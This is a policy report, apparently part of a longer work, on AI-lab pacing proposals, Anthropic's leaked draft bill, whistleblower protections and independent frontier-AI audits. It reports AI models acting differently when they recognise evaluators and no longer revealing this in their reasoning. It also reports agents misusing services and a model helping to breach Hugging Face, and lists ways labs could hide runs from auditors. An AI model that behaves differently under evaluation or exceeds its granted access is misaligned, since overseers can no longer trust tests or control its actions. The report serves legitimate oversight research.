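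Amodei also rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". In the second essay, he gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop building it if the company no longer believed it could be built safely.

Amodei wants Washington to negotiate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), his answer to people who say that slowing down means losing to China is that America has other ways to hold China back and a large enough lead to allow reasonable precautions. To restrain China, he backs the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills.

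He would like to gain a year or two, but he estimates that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If only American labs slowed down by a year or two, China would probably catch up before that time was up. He therefore needs either export controls that slow China too or a deal with China. Aschenbrenner saw the same problem and asked for a two-year lead.

The United States may find it hard to make a deal with China and also keep its lead in AI. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing could gain time without sacrificing America's advantage. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be prepared to use threats to get a mutual agreement.

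### The leaked bill

On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) describe the bill's contents.

The government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The expected harm would have to be more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, caused by a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or to any evaluator. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

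Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check the labs' models. A lab could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The evaluator would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Evaluators would certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model.

The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, in areas such as public disclosure and incident reporting. It would not override child-safety or civil-rights laws.

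Safety advocates compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. That bill would override many of the same state laws but sets standards for evaluators. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that the court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer and users, but would not have to consider the harm of allowing it. The draft also kept state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, so he thought it would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law.

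Hashim did praise the draft for being better than the FRONTIER Act on lab security and for including provisions on models that escape containment and on automated AI research. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered the critics by saying that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other complaints.

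Six weeks later Amodei took a firmer public position in his second essay, which outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not shield a company from being sued. These views are hard to reconcile with the October draft. Lawmakers will learn which position Anthropic holds when it sends them a new text.

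### The training delay

In that essay, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The company wanted the time mainly to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

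Anthropic does slow down alone, up to a point. Amodei distinguishes this from the unilateral pause he rejects by its length. A six-week delay reduces the company's lead over OpenAI without clearly giving it up. But a delay that short also achieves little, and forecasters at Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

### The critics and Anthropic's replies

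Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of contributing to the race it deplores. He argues that by racing to superintelligence so that it can lead the Race to the Top, Anthropic draws its rivals into both races, and he considers the "top" it is aiming for woefully inadequate. He adds that Amodei admits the strategy works from second place. Amodei replies that the Race to the Top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it has sometimes done so.

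In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, disputes how much time is needed. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks this would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so it would require an agreement with China. He wants labs to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that America is serious. If Lifland is right about how long the slowdown must last, Amodei's first two steps cannot achieve what Amodei hopes without the third.

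Other critics focus on Anthropic's financial interests. The company is preparing to go public, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that it was winning the race its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to slow. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf remarked that Amodei was very concerned, but not enough to delay the offering. He also rejected the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, because a bank that ignores its supervisor faces serious government penalties.

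Nvidia made a related complaint in 2025, accusing Amodei of lobbying for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would protect Anthropic from competitors that make open-source models. Anthropic answered that it stood by its support for "strong and balanced export controls", Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia had its own interest, since those controls limit where it can sell chips. Anthropic has since said that it never advocated banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

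A company about to sell shares has a motive to exaggerate the power of its product, but much less reason to tell investors that the next one will be late. The delay therefore counts against the idea that the warnings are only marketing. The October draft is more consistent with that idea, because it proposed oversight of the whole industry in a form that would have made it hard for the government to stop any particular model, including Anthropic's.

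Critics object to Amodei's position on China for opposite reasons. Leavy (2026) objects that his plan helps Beijing, in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the claim that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how long it would have to last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. Amodei has since repeated the warning, and in July he called for a crackdown on industrial-scale *distillation*, in which one company trains its model on the outputs of another's. A crackdown would help protect a lead, but it doesn't answer Bauschard's questions. Aschenbrenner at least tried to answer them with his account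 of the Gulf War.

### Whether they count as former insiders

Amodei and his co-founders are former insiders of OpenAI as it was in 2020, before ChatGPT. They witnessed how its leaders made decisions then, though they now compete with the company. Their 2026 warnings rest instead on what they see at Anthropic as its current managers. That knowledge is more recent and broader than any departed researcher's, but they choose what to disclose, and their fortunes depend on how the public and Congress react. Neither they nor the petition's signatories, nearly all of whom still work in the industry, should be counted among the people who left it and then spoke against it.

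## The Right to Warn letter and laws protecting whistleblowers

Thirteen people signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* two years before the pacing petition, without any employer's approval. Seven had left OpenAI and four still worked there. The other two came from Google DeepMind: Ramana Kumar, who had left, and Neel Nanda, who was still there and had previously worked at Anthropic. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, as did two of the former ones, so Nanda was the only current employee of either lab to sign by name. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known AI scientists, endorsed the letter.

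### What the signatories asked for

The signatories argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would not change this. They wrote that, as long as governments could not oversee the labs effectively, current and former employees were "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". In this argument, employees substitute for government oversight, so the case for relying on them weakens as that oversight improves.

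They asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company would not make or enforce agreements that ban criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by taking away vested equity.
2. It would give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to its board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. It would support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protected trade secrets.
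4. It would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

The fourth principle is the most demanding for a company, and the signatories qualified it. They accepted that staff should first try an adequate anonymous process once one existed, but wanted employees to remain free to go to the public until then.

### The gap in the law

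The signatories also complained that ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal activity, whereas no law yet regulated many of the risks that worried them. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, California's general statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, forbids employers to retaliate against employees who report to a government agency or a superior what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law. Employees are protected even if they are mistaken about the facts, but there has to be a law that the company could have broken. In 2024, no California or federal statute specified how thoroughly a lab had to test a frontier model before releasing it.

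Suppose that in 2024 an engineer at a San Francisco lab found that a new model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent. Her managers had planned six weeks of safety testing, but they cut it to one week and kept the release date. She sent her results to the state attorney general. Section 1102.5 would have protected her from being fired for reporting a legal violation, such as unpaid overtime, but not for reporting these results, because the company was legally free to test as little as it liked.

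Kokotajlo's complaint that week about Microsoft had the same weakness. Releasing a model without proper testing was bad practice, but not obviously a crime.

### California's partial answer

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It helps the engineer in two ways.

First, SB 53 widens what employees can report under the older statute, section 1102.5. Before SB 53, a lab that broke a safety promise risked little more than embarrassment. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must now publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. If a company's framework promised six weeks of testing, cutting that to one week would break the law, and any employee could report it.

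The second covers dangers that break no law. The California Legislature's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) protects a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model would have to give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control.

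The nerve-agent report would probably qualify if the engineer is a covered employee, meaning someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A colleague who designs the chat window and sees the same results might not be covered. LawAI thinks the definition could include everyone who works on information security or only a few members of the safety team, and that a court may have to decide.

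The threshold is also high. LawAI points out that the wording suggests a risk of 49 deaths is not serious enough to report. In May 2026, before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents misused Artifactory. Unless this violated OpenAI's own framework or some other law, an employee who reported it would have been protected only if they had reasonable grounds to foresee a disaster on the scale the law describes. There would have been little evidence of that in May, but the letter's signatories had this kind of early warning in mind.

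SB 53 does not cover contractors, although labs often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the removal of contractors from the bill among the changes that legislators made to satisfy opponents, along with dropping compulsory independent audits. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which both represent technology companies, still opposed the bill, while Anthropic supported it.

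Employees who sue over retaliation need only show that their report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. Judges can also order a company to stop retaliating while the case continues. But LawAI puts the state's maximum fine for retaliation at only $10,000, compared with $1 million for other violations of SB 53.

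### New York's two laws

New York's RAISE Act began with stronger whistleblower protection than California's law. As introduced in March 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered employees, contractors, unpaid advisers and corporate officers. They could report to the developer or the state attorney general an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm, even if the company was obeying the law.

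None of these protections became law. The text that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, which the New York State Senate publishes, already lacked the employee section, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that legislators had cut it earlier. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) instead attributes the loss to the amended version that Hochul signed on 27 March 2026. The final act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident to a new state office, but it doesn't protect employees whose company fires them for doing so.

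Even so, a lab employee in New York may be better protected than one in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, because New York's general whistleblower law is broader. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law, reproduced by FindLaw, protects reports of any "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", with no minimum number of deaths. It covers former employees and individual contractors. Workers must usually tell a supervisor before going to a public body, but not if they reasonably believe that the supervisor already knows and will not act. Even in 2024, the engineer with the nerve-agent results could therefore have gone straight to the authorities if she had worked in New York.

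### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. It would cover all employers nationwide, regardless of the size of their models. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who took concerns to a regulator, a law enforcement agency or any member of Congress. A worker who won a case would get the job back with double back pay. No contract could waive these rights, and companies could not force workers into private arbitration first.

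One provision of the bill would protect reports of security lapses that might let someone steal state-of-the-art AI, such as the memo Aschenbrenner says he sent to OpenAI's board. Had the bill been law, he would still have had to prove that OpenAI fired him for the memo. A court might also have had to decide whether a board member counts as someone "working for" the company.

Supporters of the bill want to change it. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by a nonprofit that helps AI whistleblowers, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) object most strongly to how the bill treats dangers that break no law. An employee would have to report a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, not just the danger itself. In the nerve-agent case, the lab could answer that a week of testing was an appropriate response, and a judge would have little precedent to go on. They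 also note that the bill omits researchers at outside organisations that test a lab's models, because they do not work for the lab.

Their point about pay matters for anyone in Kokotajlo's position. Engineers at Anthropic report median pay of about $557,000 a year, of which roughly $245,000 to $317,000 (44–57%) is equity. Courts have not settled whether back pay includes unvested shares. If it doesn't, even double back pay could leave out much of what a senior researcher loses.

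PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists the bill as still with the Senate's health and labor committee. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Grassley welcomed a letter from 22 groups urging that committee to take it up. In August 2026, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) were still urging Congress to strengthen the bill in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

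Congress could also weaken California's protections. The draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If a final law also overrode SB 53's employee provisions, and Congress had not passed Grassley's bill, staff in California would have only the legal protection they had in 2024.

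| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | Section 740 (New York) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | All employees for violations of law; only "covered employees" for catastrophic risks | Nobody; no employee section | Current and former employees, individual contractors | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they may report | Violations of SB 53; catastrophic risks | – | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Violations of federal law involving AI; failure to respond appropriately to a danger; security lapses |
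| To whom | Attorney general, federal authorities, superiors, colleagues with power to investigate | – | Supervisor, then a public body | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, superiors |
| Main remedies | Damages, legal fees, court orders against retaliation | – | Reinstatement, lost pay, punitive damages in the worst cases | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 2027 | In force | In committee at last report, summer 2026 |

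California's SB 53 adopts part of the letter's second principle. Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to whoever used it, and share the reports with directors every quarter. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) credits the law with these requirements but criticizes it overall. SB 53 also bans contracts that stop covered employees from making the reports it protects, which is a narrow version of the first principle. Neither state's law nor the federal bill expressly protects an employee who goes to the press, so none of the three adopts the fourth principle.

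### Why people who disagree could sign it

The letter does not propose how fast anyone should build AI or mention China, and it opens by affirming AI's potential for "unprecedented benefits". Kokotajlo signed it while accusing OpenAI of racing recklessly. Nanda, who stayed at Google DeepMind, wrote on X that he had nothing he wanted to warn about at his current or former employer. He signed because he thought any lab trying to build AGI had to earn the public's trust, and that protecting whistleblowers was a first step.

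Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a narrower reason, writing on X that labs were reassuring the public mostly through voluntary commitments and that outsiders had no good way to tell whether the labs kept them. William Saunders told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that he had resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI, on its own, to make responsible decisions about AGI. A person can hold either view and still oppose a pause.

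Kokotajlo developed the argument that October in an article for Time with Dean Ball, a policy writer who was sceptical of most AI regulation and later worked on the Trump administration's AI plan. They disagreed about how dangerous AI was likely to be, but both wanted labs to disclose more about their most capable systems and the law to protect whistleblowers. Their dispute depended partly on facts that only the labs had. Disclosure would show whether governments had reason to act, as Kokotajlo expected, or could leave the industry alone, as Ball did.

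This is a good argument for making transparency the first step, but whistleblowing gives a skewed picture. Employees don't risk their jobs to report that a model passed its tests, so a government that learned about labs only from worried employees would hear about failures with little idea how common they were. SB 53 also requires routine reports from the companies, which help correct for this.

### Secrets, internal channels and the power to act

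Companies and governments have a legitimate interest in secrecy. An employee who reveals how a model escaped its sandbox may help someone repeat the escape, and one who describes a training method may be giving it to a competitor or to China. The letter's signatories accepted this by exempting trade secrets from their third principle. SB 53 protects secrecy further by directing reports to officials, who need not release them under public records law and must strongly consider trade secrets and national security before sharing them with other parts of government.

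That answers the objection for confidential reports to the authorities, but not for the fourth principle, under which employees might decide for themselves that other processes had failed and then publish. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure only if earlier reports had led to no adequate action, the danger was imminent and serious, or reporting through the usual channels would be futile or bring retaliation. They would exclude classified information. These rules are tighter than the letter's, though a mistaken employee could still do harm under them.

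Companies can also reply that they already have internal channels. A week before the letter appeared, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee that included many of its board members, according to VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for ‘right to warn’*. An internal channel is often the quickest way to fix a problem, because the people who receive the report can change the product. It works badly when those people are responsible for the problem, and anonymity offers limited protection on a small team. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly bar a company from trying to identify who made a report.

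It can be hard to judge whether a firing is retaliation. In January 2026, according to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, not for her objections. She denies the accusation. SB 53 had just come into force, but child-safety concerns like these would not normally count as a catastrophic risk, so the law would probably protect her only if she had also reported a violation of it.

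The most damaging objection is that disclosure alone does not stop a dangerous release. Suppose the engineer makes her report in 2026, the law protects her, and the attorney general believes her. If the company has broken its own framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. If the framework allowed the release, LawAI finds that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene, and that the state emergency office, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make a lab change its plans. The version of New York's RAISE Act that Hochul first signed prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the 2026 amendment removed the ban, Cooley reports.

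Disclosure can still change a company's behavior by embarrassing it. OpenAI released most of its former staff from their non-disparagement agreements six days after Vox revealed them, without a regulator ordering it to. But that information reached the public through the press, the only route that none of these laws expressly protects. OpenAI also lost little by releasing its former staff, whereas delaying a flagship model could cost it billions.

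Laws also take time. SB 53 came into force 19 months after the letter, and California's attorney general does not have to publish annual summaries of employees' reports until 2027. That pace may suit Ball, who expected disclosure to show that little more was needed, but it is much harder to accept for Kokotajlo, who thinks superintelligence could arrive within a few years.

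## Miles Brundage's plan for independent audits

Miles Brundage wants outsiders to check the labs whether or not anyone has complained. A whistleblower law helps only if an employee notices a problem and decides to report it. Brundage worked at OpenAI for six years and ended as Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness, according to AI Frontiers' *Miles Brundage*. In that role, he advised the company on how to prepare for AGI. He also led its policy research.

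Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, apparently on good terms. In a post quoted in *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*, he wrote that he expected to have more impact at a non-profit, where he could publish more freely, and that OpenAI had offered to support his work. He also wanted more time for problems that affect the whole industry. The article suggested a further motive, because OpenAI was reportedly trying to become a for-profit company at the time, but Brundage did not give that as a reason. He was blunter in March 2025, when he accused OpenAI of "rewriting history" about its 2019 launch of GPT-2, Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*.

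Brundage concluded from his time at OpenAI that labs decide for themselves how much outside scrutiny to accept, and nobody makes them work with independent experts. "They kind of write their own rules," he said in Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). A policy researcher at a lab is well placed to know this, and outsiders can confirm much of it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. The few who got more usually worked under confidential contracts, and the developer had a large say in what they tested, when, and what they could publish.

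### What an auditor would examine

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper with 48 authors, sets out what should replace those arrangements. Auditors would check whether a company's claims about safety and security are true, and judge its conduct against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or sabotage of models and data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

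Brundage and his co-authors want auditors to examine the whole company, because an auditor could test a lab's public chatbot thoroughly and still miss most of the danger. The lab might be using a more capable model internally, or it might loosen a filter a week after the test. Its public product might be well protected while the model's weights are exposed to theft. The paper uses the term "abstraction errors" for mistakes that come from judging a whole company by one part of it. An audit of OpenAI's public products would not have covered the unreleased model that helped break into Hugging Face.

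Auditors would therefore look together at the models and the software around them, the computing hardware, and how the company makes decisions. They would ask who can approve a release and what pressure the people who wrote the safety documents faced.

All this requires much more access than evaluators usually get. With *black-box* access, an auditor sends a model requests and reads its answers, as a customer does. *Gray-box* access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the reasoning it writes before answering. *White-box* access covers the whole model, including its weights. Auditors would also get incident reports, decision records and interviews with staff. They would test versions of the model without safety filters to see what it could do if the filters failed.

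Labs have good reason to fear leaks. Brundage and his coauthors suggest that auditors work on the lab's premises or on its laptops, and that the lab show its most sensitive material to only some of the team. The lab must not see the auditors' test questions, since it could train the model to pass. If the lab refuses access without a good reason, the auditors should count the refusal against it.

The paper's rules on independence draw heavily on the case of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so it had a strong financial reason not to upset its client and was partly checking work it had helped design. Under the paper's rules, lead auditors could not own shares in the lab they audit, and their firms could not depend heavily on one client or mix auditing with consulting.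 People moving between labs and audit firms would have to wait before taking certain roles.

These rules are hard to apply in such a small field. Many people who understand frontier models own shares in the companies that make them, and excluding them all might leave too few auditors. Brundage and his coauthors would let recent lab employees do narrow technical jobs on an audit that someone else leads. They would also prefer that labs not pay their own auditors. Insurers could pay instead, or a regulator could pay from an industry levy. They did not choose among these options, but they wanted progress by the end of 2026.

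### Four levels of assurance

Auditors can find an honest company's mistakes fairly easily, but a dishonest company is much harder to check because someone can switch off a safety feature in a moment or carry a model's weights out of a data center on a USB stick. The paper acknowledges that financial auditors have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud.

Its main technical answer is *compute accounting*. Auditors would measure how much work a lab's chips had done and compare that with the training runs and services the lab had declared. If the chips had run for 100 million hours and the lab could explain only 90 million, the unexplained 10 million would limit how large a hidden model could be. Auditors would also sample computer logs at random, and employees could earn a reward for exposing something the company had concealed.

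Few audits need all of this, so the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far to trust an audit's conclusions. It describes its cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Length and access | What it can detect | What it would miss | Rough cost | Ready when (January 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Anything the company conceals; differences between its documents and its practice | $300,000–$600,000 | Already possible |
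| AAL-2, moderate | Months; gray-box access, internal records, staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of good test results; broken internal rules | Hidden training runs; problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access, continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undeclared training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
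| AAL-4, very high ("treaty-grade") | Continuous; surprise inspections, tamper-evident hardware records | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Wholly new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

The authors recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

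Suppose the lab whose engineer found the nerve-agent problem publicly claims that it tested its new model for six weeks before release and that, with the safeguards on, the model gives novices no useful help in making such a weapon.

At AAL-1, an auditor spends three weeks asking the model unpublished chemistry questions, with the filters on and off, and trying to trick it into answering. If the answers aren't alarming, the auditor can report finding no evidence that the model reliably helps novices. But the auditor has to trust the company's claim that its own testing lasted six weeks.

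At AAL-2, the auditor asks for the testing logs and finds that they cover one week. The auditor then reruns some of the company's tests, reads the record of the release decision and interviews the people involved, who may include the engineer. The auditor can now report that part of the company's claim is false. The auditor also checks that customers are using the model the team tested, but could still miss a second copy running inside the company without filters. Finding that copy would probably require the monitoring and compute accounting of AAL-3.

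### AVERI, insurers and customers

Brundage co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in 2025 and launched it publicly in January 2026. AVERI is a think tank that works out how audits should be done and tries to create demand for them. It plans some pilot audits but does not intend to become a large audit firm.

AllMind's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* reported that at its launch AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought to pay 14 staff for two years. According to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026), AVERI takes no cash from frontier developers but accepts free use of their models. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage listed offers of free model credits from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab,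 and wrote that no donor provides a majority of the funding. The donors include current and former lab employees below executive level, and the AI Underwriting Company, which works on AI insurance and could gain business if audits became normal.

That donor fits Brundage's strategy of creating demand for audits without waiting for a law. An insurer that covers a hospital's use of AI wants to know how often the model fails, and could charge the hospital less for choosing an audited one. Large customers could refuse to buy unaudited models, and governments could do the same for health and defence. Labs would then seek audits to win business, much as manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories to test their goods for safety. Its mark goes on 22 billion products a year.

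Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that customers have little influence over a company such as Safe Superintelligence, which has not made selling to businesses a priority. They also acknowledge that insurance suits ordinary failures, such as an agent deleting a client's files, much better than the uncertain dangers of developing frontier models, which most former insiders worry about more. In product testing, they note, governments have often had to make audits compulsory before every company took part.

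Brundage and his co-authors therefore want private auditors under public supervision. A body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to inspect financial auditors, would set standards and could bar bad auditors. They doubt that government agencies could pay enough to do all the auditing themselves, and they would rather not give one institution so much power over AI.

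In September, Stan (2026) reported in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that California had passed SB 813, which provides for certifying independent verifiers by 2028. Later that month, the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence also called for outside assessments.

### What METR had already done

METR, founded by Beth Barnes, another former OpenAI researcher, was doing some of this work before AVERI existed. It has tested models for both OpenAI and Anthropic. Brundage and colleagues count its review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 among the first AAL-1 audits. METR examined Anthropic's methods, test results and descriptions of the safeguards. It has also read an unredacted safety document and told the public whether the redactions in the published version were reasonable.

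When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it also estimated how the risk might grow with future systems, using expectations that OpenAI had shared privately. But METR still had little access to the labs. As of January 2026, the authors knew of pilots by METR and a similar group, Apollo Research, that had involved limited internal documents and a single staff interview. They knew of no outside assessment of any frontier lab's safety culture.

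METR later investigated the Hugging Face breach. Stan reported that the inquiry used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units of text by which labs charge for their models, and that OpenAI paid for the credits. That expense alone falls within the range the paper had estimated for an entire AAL-1 audit. It also made METR dependent on the company it was investigating. AVERI's refusal of cash does not fully solve this problem, since a lab can withdraw free credits as easily as a grant.

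### False assurance, capture and weak tests

A favourable audit can make a company look safer than it is. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out that the White House accord defines neither who may conduct an assessment nor what counts as independence. One lab could hire a demanding evaluator and another could commission a narrow test, and both would keep their promise. Customers might mistake the narrow test for approval of the whole system. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter requirements, but she is right that the accord leaves these terms undefined.

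Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit report state its assurance level, its scope and what the auditors could not see. Its findings would lapse when the system changed significantly. These details should help insurers and regulators, who will read them, but the public is more likely to hear only that the model passed. Financial auditors have the same problem, because people expect an audit to rule out fraud and the auditors promise much less.

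Auditors can also become too close to the company. Amodei's plan to place evaluators inside labs makes this more likely, according to two specialists Krywko interviewed for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, expects evaluators with a badge and a desk to go to staff drinks and make friends, which would make it hard for them to criticise the company. Lilian Edwards, a legal scholar, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both also distrusted Anthropic's plan to keep the right to redact sensitive material, although Amodei had ruled out redacting a finding just because it was unfavourable.

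Yet Chiodo also says that auditors need access to people above all, and that a million documents are no more useful to them than none. The contact with staff that lets auditors understand a lab may also make them sympathetic to it. American regulators accept this risk when they station inspectors in large banks and nuclear plants. The paper proposes limiting it with waiting periods, several audit teams and an oversight body that can repeat an audit to check the result. An authority outside the lab would have to enforce these safeguards, whereas Anthropic's draft bill would have let evaluators certify themselves.

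Trusting the company instead has a worse record. American aviation regulators let Boeing certify 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator said they felt undue pressure from managers.

The tests themselves are a harder problem. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, writes in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it "remains notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Even a good test shows only the harm that testers managed to get a model to do, and the model may be capable of more.

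Models may also behave differently for an auditor. Krywko reported that in August 2026 researchers at the non-profit lab Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the person appeared to be an AI lab employee. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer ones no longer do, and Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said the field doesn't really know how to solve this. Chiodo suggested sampling a model's behaviour in situations it does not recognise as tests. Steinhardt objected that sampling would not reveal new problems before they happened.

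Auditing the whole company avoids part of this difficulty. An auditor can check whether a lab guarded its weights, ran the tests it promised or overruled its safety staff without a reliable measure of a model's intentions. But people who fear loss of control care most about whether a very capable model would turn against its makers, and an auditor has only the same immature science as the lab to answer that question.

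Skilled people are scarce too. In January the paper estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, which would require many more people.

### Audits and the speed of AI

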